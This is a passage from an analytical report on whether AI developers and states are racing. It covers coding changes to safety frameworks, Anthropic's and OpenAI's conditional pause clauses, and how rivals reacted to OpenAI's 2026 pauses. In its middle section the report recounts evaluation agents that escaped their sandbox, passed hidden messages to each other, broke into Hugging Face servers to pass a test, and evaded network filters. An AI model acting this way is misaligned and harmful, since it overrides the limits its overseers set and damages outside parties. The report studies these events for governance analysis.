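| Statement | Matching action | Cost | Who benefits from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's advisers: race to acquire AGI | No public programme to build AGI; Genesis is the nearest | None to the advisers | Companies and laboratories that would receive the money |
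| Trump: "whoever wins AI, wins" | Rejects a slowdown | Little, unless there is an accident | Companies that want fewer rules |
| Gil: Genesis must keep pace with China | Senate draft of about $467.8 million | Real but small | The Energy Department and its laboratories |
| Executives: we will let auditors in | Voluntary Accord | Little so far | Companies hoping to avoid a binding law |
| US officials: keep advanced chips from China | Licence rule of 16 November, with exceptions | Lost sales and possible retaliation | US data-centre operators exempt from the rule |
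| Alibaba: we are working towards superintelligence | 380 billion yuan over three years | High for the company | Alibaba's cloud business |
| Xi: keep AI under human control | Dialogue and a planned warning channel | Little so far | China's reputation as a responsible power |

A state race to superintelligence would probably require sacrifices that ordinary competition in AI does not. In the United States, the strongest evidence of such a race would be the government taking control of a frontier developer's computing or claiming priority over its paying customers. Congress appropriating tens of billions of dollars specifically to build AGI would also be evidence. In China, the strongest evidence would be the government taking advanced chips from several companies and concentrating them in one project. This would be especially informative because China has fewer of these chips, so every company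 that lost them would fall further behind.

Secrecy would be strong evidence that either country was racing to superintelligence. Officials might classify research on training methods, restrict researchers' travel or, in China, order companies to stop publishing their models' weights. Any one of these measures could have another explanation, such as fear of cyberattacks, but several together, aimed at the most general models, would be hard to explain except as an attempt to get there first. A complete halt to American chip sales to China would also be some evidence, particularly if Trump accepted that it would end the trade truce.

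Suppose half of the governments racing to superintelligence would take control of their leading developer's computers, but only 2% of governments competing in AI generally would. The likelihood ratio is then 25. Seeing a government take control should raise the probability that it is racing to superintelligence from, say, 18% to about 84%.

Military AI projects, subsidies for chip factories and targets for using AI in hospitals are poor tests of whether a country is pursuing superintelligence, since a country with no interest in it would want them too. The next useful evidence from Washington will be the final appropriation for Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force's report. If the report recommends a government programme to build more capable general models, Congress's decision on whether to fund it will matter most.

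## Reading changes to developers' safety commitments

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance what it will give up to be cautious, such as a release date or several months of training. If it later weakens those promises because a rival is close behind, that is fairly direct evidence of a race. But developers also revise frameworks because a promise proved unworkable or a new law covers the same ground, and they don't always point out what they have changed, so it is best to compare the old and new texts before guessing at motives.

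### How to code a revision

A good way to compare two versions is to start with the old one and look for each of its promises in the new one. A reader who starts with the new version will notice what the company added but can easily miss what it removed. Archived copies are useful because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found nine such replacements. In one of them, from March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the frontier.

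A promise has changed only if it now binds the company differently. Zhu checks what the promise covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they must act, what they must publish and what follows from a bad test result. On firmness, "will" is stronger than "aim to", which is stronger than "may". The reader can mark each promise as stronger, weaker, moved to another document or only reworded, and list new promises separately. A promise that seems to be missing may have moved to a compliance policy, so the reader needs to check the company's other documents before calling it removed.

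The company's own account of the revision is best read after a clause-by-clause comparison, because changelogs tend to describe themes and can make that comparison seem unnecessary. Readers can then check whether the company identifies each change, states its direction and gives a reason. The last step is to list events from the months around the revision, such as a rival's release, a law taking effect, or a new model that the old text would have delayed. The timing can't prove a motive, but it suggests which explanations to test.

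The table codes seven real changes. The last comes from the changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the rest come from Zhu.

| Developer and date | Earlier text | Later text | Code | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Weaker | Yes, with reasons |
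| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Weaker | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress | Threshold at "substantially" faster than historical rates | Weaker | Partly: the company reported "sharpened" definitions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Weaker | No |
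| Anthropic, February 2026 | Plan independent security audits | More general wording in a compliance document | Moved | No |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Same commitments, corrected punctuation | Reworded | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No right for its oversight trust to request outside review | The trust can request one | Stronger | Yes |

Some changes weaken a commitment in one respect and strengthen it in another. Meta's new text permits releases that the old one ruled out, but it also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu counts such mixed changes as weakenings.

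### What the studies found

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Excluding mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Neither figure includes the 173 promises that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, changes in the two directions are nearly even, at about 250 to 230. The count also gives a review schedule the same weight as a promise to pause training. It shows that developers have loosened many promises while adding others, but not whether the frameworks have become weaker overall.

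Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account of them. Zhu found that for 64% of the 392 changes in the eight revisions, someone who read only the account would not learn that the particular promise had changed in the direction it did. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of the changes, the account did not mention even the general type of promise. That rate was similar for weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%). Developers apparently tend to mention the subject of a weakening without making its direction clear.

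These figures depend partly on judgement. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually. Three fresh runs of the model then produced different codes for 249 rows in all. Zhu re-examined these, had Claude code them again blind, and made 37 further corrections. Together, these checks lowered the stricter figure for unannounced changes from 67% to 64% and the looser one from 53% to 30%. The share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, so it deserves more trust. No other human coded the changes independently, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

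Zhu's count doesn't measure how demanding the frameworks were to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

Two developers weakened commitments while the study was under way. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments but later said that it may do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while improving its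 internal practices.

A company can also leave a promise in place and not keep it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that companies began signing in 2023. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

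Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that the weights are easy to steal. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But without public evidence, the public can't tell whether the companies kept their promise, and comparing versions of a framework wouldn't help.

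### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. The original version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for them.

Anthropic loosened this promise in two steps. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu codes this as an unannounced weakening. In its changelog, Anthropic instead described the update as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This description had some basis, since the policy still included a promise to pause training if a new model reached a certain capability before the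 matching security was ready.

The February 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed that promise too. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

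Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is strongest and when an unconditional promise would have mattered most.

Anthropic announced this change prominently, but much of the rest of the revision was harder to follow. Zhu counts 86 substantive changes, of which 26 were additions. The other 60 changed existing promises, and 56 of those weakened, removed or moved them. Anthropic clearly identified only 28 of the 86 in its account of the revision. It has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

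#### The company's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge and still not be shown to be dangerous. This ambiguity weakened the public case for other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it might be impossible for any company to meet the highest safety requirements alone. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

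In the policy, Anthropic added that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so the revision is evidence of how Anthropic expected its rivals to behave if it paused, not of any observed response.

#### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the changes, defended them in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues quote a supporting passage from the old text, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones.

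Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise anyway. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the revision as a question of trust, since the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. Another noted that Karnofsky himself had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

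Both sides have a point, since the policy contained an exit but employees seem to have made the promise sound firmer than it was. Anyone coding a framework's commitments should treat such an exit as part of the promise, however firm the surrounding language is.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

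Anthropic has acted more cautiously than the new text requires. It held back its Mythos model and later delayed pretraining, as described earlier. But a developer can drop voluntary caution at any time without amending a document, so outsiders would get less warning than if a written commitment changed.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. According to Zhu, section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities (OpenAI's two danger levels) without comparable protection. OpenAI listed this provision in its changelog.

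OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only if a rival releases a risky system, which outsiders can observe. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lapses as soon as the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, which would be much harder for outsiders to check. But OpenAI's clause could weaken protections on models the public already uses, while Anthropic's conditions concern only whether it must delay.

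Such clauses become more dangerous when several developers have them. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets it consider how much risk its model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic threat. If one careless developer released a dangerous system, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards, Google DeepMind's added risk would look smaller, and Meta's model might no longer be the only one enabling the threat. Standards could fall at all three companies without anyone revising a framework. Comparing versions would miss this, so readers also need to watch for events that trigger existing clauses.

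After the summer of 2026, OpenAI visibly changed mainly its conduct and what it asked of governments. It paused some training in September, and in November Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds for the industry. Neither step removed the exception in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. Zhu's collection runs to the end of July 2026, and the latest version of the framework in it is still the one from 2025. The first thing worth checking in any later version is whether OpenAI has kept section 4.3. Dropping it while rivals kept similar exceptions would meaningfully strengthen the framework, because OpenAI would be accepting a possible disadvantage.

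### Revisions that strengthened commitments

Three of the twelve revisions in Zhu's study strengthened more existing promises than they weakened. In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten promises and weakened six. Meta strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57 that month. The third was a small revision by xAI in December 2025.

Anthropic has also tightened parts of its policy since February. In April, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic had promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports and said it would "strongly consider" pausing even when its specific commitments didn't require a pause.

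At least one change weakened a commitment by narrowing its scope. The February version promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the July version promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. There may be a good security reason for this change.

Anthropic's firm new promises mostly concern reporting and oversight, which burden a developer far less than a long pause would. Even a developer in a fierce race could keep them, so they provide little evidence about whether Anthropic would give up a lead. They may still do some good, since an outside reviewer could expose a risk that the company would rather ignore.

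### Competition, poor drafting or new law

The usual explanations for a weakened promise lead us to expect different changes. If the promise was badly drafted, we would expect the developer to replace it with a clearer one of similar strength. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic allowed six months instead of three between some comprehensive assessments, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The new promise is weaker on paper but could plausibly improve safety. Changes like this are a reason to fund better evaluation methods, but they are weak evidence about the race.

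Clarifying a safety commitment can also suit the developer that made it. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that AI has not crossed its threshold for automated research if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. This settles a real ambiguity, but Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on the same threshold, so the narrower reading may also mean they apply later.

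When developers change their commitments because of new legal duties, the changes should follow the wording or timing of a law. Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and said it did so to match its regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires an assessment at least every twelve months, so a legal minimum may have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

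California's law could have a similar effect. As Stelling and colleagues explain, it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company might respond by replacing precise promises with vague ones. But in Zhu's data, 78% of changes to existing promises weakened them before the law took effect in January 2026, and 72% did afterwards, so the law can't explain most of the weakening. If law does explain a particular change, the next step is to check whether the legal duty is stronger or weaker than the promise it replaced.

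Competition best explains the form of Anthropic's February revision. Ambiguous thresholds and unattainable security explain it less well, because without rivals Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds, waited until the security was attainable, and kept an unconditional pause. Instead, Anthropic made delay depend on what competitors had built and how careful they were.

Even then, rivals may have failed to match a promise because they feared antitrust law rather than because they were reckless. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear can deter companies from cooperating on safety even if it is unfounded. An agreement to pause, for example, could look like competitors conspiring to restrict output. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what companies could do together. If legal uncertainty is a large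 part of the problem, clear permission to coordinate might achieve more than persuading another company to make a promise by itself.

When a developer drops a safety promise because rivals would not match it, that is evidence against relying on unilateral restraint. It does not show that a binding rule would fail, because such a rule would remove much of the disadvantage that made the promise hard to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of developers willing to pause alone would drop such a promise, compared with 75% of those unwilling to. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so a dropped promise should lower the estimated chance that Anthropic would pause alone from 40% to about 21%. But developers that would obey a law binding everyone have much the same reason to drop a unilateral promise as those that would resist it. The likelihood ratio for whether a developer would obey the law is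 therefore close to 1, and a dropped promise should barely change that estimate.

Anthropic wrote in the February policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers. That was easy to write, and it doesn't show that the company would support a particular bill. A funder who had counted on voluntary pauses should lower p, the chance that prevention holds, by however much those pauses contributed to it. The part of p that depends on legislation should change only with evidence about legislators, enforcement and other countries.

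## Reading reactions to a rival's advance or pause

Safety frameworks describe what a developer intends to do if a rival gets ahead or behaves recklessly. When a rival releases a surprisingly strong model or suddenly pauses, outsiders can see what the developer actually does. The event is a rough natural experiment because the other developers did not choose its timing. If they change course soon afterwards, the rival's move is a plausible reason.

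### How to study a shock

Financial economists do something similar in event studies. To measure how a merger announcement affected a share price, they estimate how the price would have moved anyway, given what the rest of the market did that day, and subtract this from the actual movement. For an AI developer:

Reaction = what it did − what it would have done without the shock

Nobody can observe the second term, so most of the work goes into estimating it.

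The event date should be the day the other developers learned of the shock, which may be weeks after it happened. The length of the window depends on how quickly the behavior being measured can change. A company can cut a price overnight and move a launch by a few weeks, but it needs months to train a different model. A longer window catches slower reactions but also includes more changes with unrelated causes. Eight weeks seems reasonable for release dates and testing, and perhaps six months for staffing.

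The next step is to list what each developer had already planned, using only statements and documents from before the event date. Headlines don't reliably show what a plan covers. Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) both presented it as a pause on releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's existing models stayed available.

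Analysts can then compare the plan with what happened, preferably using numbers such as how many days a release date moved, how long safety testing lasted, and how many people changed jobs. Leaked memos and interviews with worried people are evidence of alarm and are best recorded separately.

A change of plan may still have another cause. Suppose a developer releases its main model 20 days early after a rival's launch, but its unrelated products also arrive 12 days early because it has hired more engineers. Then only about eight of the 20 days are likely to be a reaction to the rival. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, requires a product or company that the rival's move did not affect.

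### Three earlier advances

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in limited tests. It announced Bard, based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups. Testing seems to have suffered, since Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled staff who thought Bard was not ready. This is the clearest of the three cases, because release policy, staffing and testing all changed within five months.

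The reaction to DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was louder but harder to measure. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call. Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said three days before R1's release that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. Microsoft had also published its $80 billion data-centre plan before R1. American officials restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then reversed the decision that summer.

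The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. This cut matters more than the stock market panic, but DeepSeek was at most one cause of the shorter tests, since Shepparton News describes OpenAI as having sped up its vetting of new models over several years as competition grew.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, postponed work on advertising and other products, and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1. The press reported that some employees had wanted more time, while the company's head of applications said the model had been in preparation for many months. The staff moves are therefore good evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Gemini 3, but the release date is weaker evidence.

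In all three cases the alarm was public within weeks, but only Google in 2023 clearly changed its release policy. Someone who judged the reactions only by the alarm would have thought all three were about equally strong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of 2026 offer a chance to see how rivals react when a leading developer slows down instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company's slowdown began. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Many of them got stuck, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

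Agents running an internal research model found that they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied software to their test environments. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then looked elsewhere for ways to pass the test, and from 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most already had the answers they needed, but carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found those answers.

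An OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important this was. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. This was careless, but a company without rivals could have made the same mistakes, so the incident is poor evidence that competition caused them.

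### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let some of the work resume under tighter controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

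The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. At least part of the slowdown therefore followed from a written commitment, which is some evidence that such commitments can still affect companies' behaviour.

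OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August after concluding that Astra had reached the critical level, but that its new safeguards were good enough for release. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had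 checked the repair and tested its defences by attacking them. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The 11 days start with the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later, so most of its models were probably idle for less than 11 days.

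Outsiders can't confirm that the problems were solved. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

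During the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI still sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore got a new top model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

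OpenAI made a sacrifice by shelving a nearly finished flagship model while rivals were close. But its agents had already attacked another company, so it also had good commercial and legal reasons not to sell a model that exceeded its instructions. If 60% of developers willing to accept a disadvantage for safety, and 30% of unwilling ones, would have behaved as OpenAI did between July and October, the likelihood ratio is 2. That would raise the estimated probability that OpenAI is willing to accept such a disadvantage from 20% to about 33%, the same change as for Anthropic's delay.

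### When rivals could have known

OpenAI often disclosed its decisions well after it made them.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Early August | 7 August |
| Two-week training pause | Between 20 July and 18 August | 18 August |
| Largest training run restarts | 28 August | 1 September |
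| Second pause begins | 20 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |
| Second pause ends | 1 October | 23 October |

It is unclear when the first pause began because OpenAI did not answer questions about it, according to Shepparton News. The pause had apparently ended before OpenAI announced it, so rivals could not publicly match it while it lasted. They knew only that the largest run was still on hold.

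The second pause has the opposite problem. For three weeks after OpenAI restarted, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought it was still paused. A rival that waited for OpenAI during those weeks would have lost ground without knowing it. That is a practical reason for developers to report the end of a pause as promptly as its beginning.

The trigger is also easy to get wrong. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the second pause to agents that had probed government websites, but OpenAI's explanation concerns the incident of 20 September. An event study should use the date the pause became public in either case, but the explanation affects whether rivals would have expected to face the same problem.

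### What the rivals did

The table lists some of the main releases during this period, with dates from news reports by Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google.

| Release | Date | Last major news of OpenAI holding back | Days since that news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Work on Astra slowed | 3 |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Work on Astra slowed | 5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Training pause | 14 |
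| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Training pause | 35 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 2 |

No company can train and test a frontier model in two weeks, so rivals must have been preparing most of these releases before they heard that OpenAI was slowing down. At most, they could have moved a launch by a few days or cut final testing short. Outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing the original schedules.

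On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its training pause four days later. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and was pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's.

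This could be a case of matching. But Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with. It had admitted in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. It also launched Fable 5.1 the day after the disclosure, so its caution did not extend to products that were ready.

Anthropic's long hold on Mythos cannot have been a response to these events, because it ended in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The hold may have influenced OpenAI, though. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces the whole cautious period back to Mythos. If OpenAI was following Anthropic's example, it waited for less time. It released Astra about four weeks after announcing it, while Anthropic announced Mythos in April and held it for about two months.

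Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which may reflect caution about a powerful model. By mid-November it had also released Gemini 4 Carbon, at a lower launch price than GPT-6 Astra's. Zuckerberg revealed in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. That month Elon Musk, who controls xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing without giving anything up.

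Rivals gained ground on OpenAI in the autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores from an independent index that combines many tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on its release in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The original GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, so two rivals had passed OpenAI's best released model while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing that model might have kept OpenAI ahead of one or both, but nobody has published a score for it.

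The evidence fits better with rivals mostly ignoring OpenAI's pauses and carrying on with their plans than with rivals exploiting them. Rivals did take some precautions, but their own incidents explain those at least as well as the pauses do. To exploit a pause, a company would have to do something extra because OpenAI had stopped, such as bringing a launch forward or shortening its tests, and there is no good evidence here that any did.

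Rivals' lack of a clear response to these short, poorly publicised pauses is only weak evidence that they would ignore a longer one. Suppose a developer that would match a serious slowdown had a 70% chance of showing no clear response to such pauses, and a developer that wouldn't match one had a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.74, so someone who had put a 30% chance on a rival matching a serious slowdown should lower that only to about 24%.

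### OpenAI's return to racing

OpenAI's behaviour after the pauses may be more revealing than its rivals'. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after resuming training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its main prices by 20% compared with GPT-6 Astra and advertised better results than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. This is normal competition, and it shows that OpenAI had not decided to leave the race when it held back in the autumn.

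The new model was also riskier in one important respect. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The company appears willing to stop when it finds a specific fault and to continue once it thinks the fault is fixed, even if the next model is closer to automating AI research.

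The 47 days don't show whether OpenAI hurried to make up for lost time, because much of the work may have been finished before the pause. Better evidence would come from comparing how many days of safety testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each received, and from running GPT-6.2 Astra through the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Other explanations for the restraint

Several companies had similar accidents at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models get out of their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two companies may therefore tighten their controls because each found the same problem, not because one is copying the other.

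In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares, which makes their reasons for any delay harder to judge. Siegler mentions the cynical view that they wanted to rein in their spending first. A company about to list also has more to lose from another accident. But investors may dislike a gap in releases, so it isn't clear whether a listing makes a pause more or less likely. Siegler also raises the simpler possibility that the companies were short of computing capacity and would have had to delay something anyway.

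Governments were also watching. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay before announcing it, and both companies faced a voluntary federal review of new models whose details were not public. A slowdown meant to avoid stricter rules is still real, but it might end if the threat of regulation faded.

Keeping staff may have been another reason for the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Even a company that cared only about winning might pause briefly to keep its researchers.

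Altman told an interviewer that the pause was not about one incident and that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This is plausible, but it makes the episode harder to use as an experiment, because there is no clear event date if the models became more worrying gradually.

### A cleaner test

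A better test would begin with one developer announcing a pause in advance, giving its start and end dates and listing the work that would stop. The pause should last long enough to tempt rivals to take advantage of it. American frontier companies are usually only months apart, and CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI's two pauses came to 25 days at most, whereas a three-month pause would put a typical lead at risk.

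Before the announcement, every large developer would give an outside evaluator its release schedule, its planned testing time and the size of its safety staff. The evaluator could later report how far each developer had departed from its plan. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they can see schedules that companies would never publish. The test would also need a quiet period, with no recent accident at a rival and no law about to take effect. It would also need a baseline for what developers do when nobody has paused.

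Rivals' release dates and testing periods would show fairly clearly how they reacted to the pause. If they kept to their schedules, they would have ignored it. Earlier releases or shorter tests would mean they had taken advantage of it, and later releases or longer tests would mean they had matched it. Any difference in their reaction when they could verify that the first company had stopped would show how much a monitored agreement could add to voluntary restraint.

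Nobody is likely to arrange all of this, but some of it is easy. Anthropic's delay to January has an approximate end date, so it is a better test than either of OpenAI's pauses. If evaluators recorded the other developers' current plans before the delay ended, they could at least establish whether anyone sped up while Anthropic waited.

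## Working out what kind of race it is

The four indicators can show that developers or states are racing, but not whether they would stop if their rivals did. Two companies that both rush to release new models may each want to race whatever the other does, or each may want to stop and continue only because it doesn't trust the other to stop too. Outsiders would see much the same budgets, launches and speeches in both cases.

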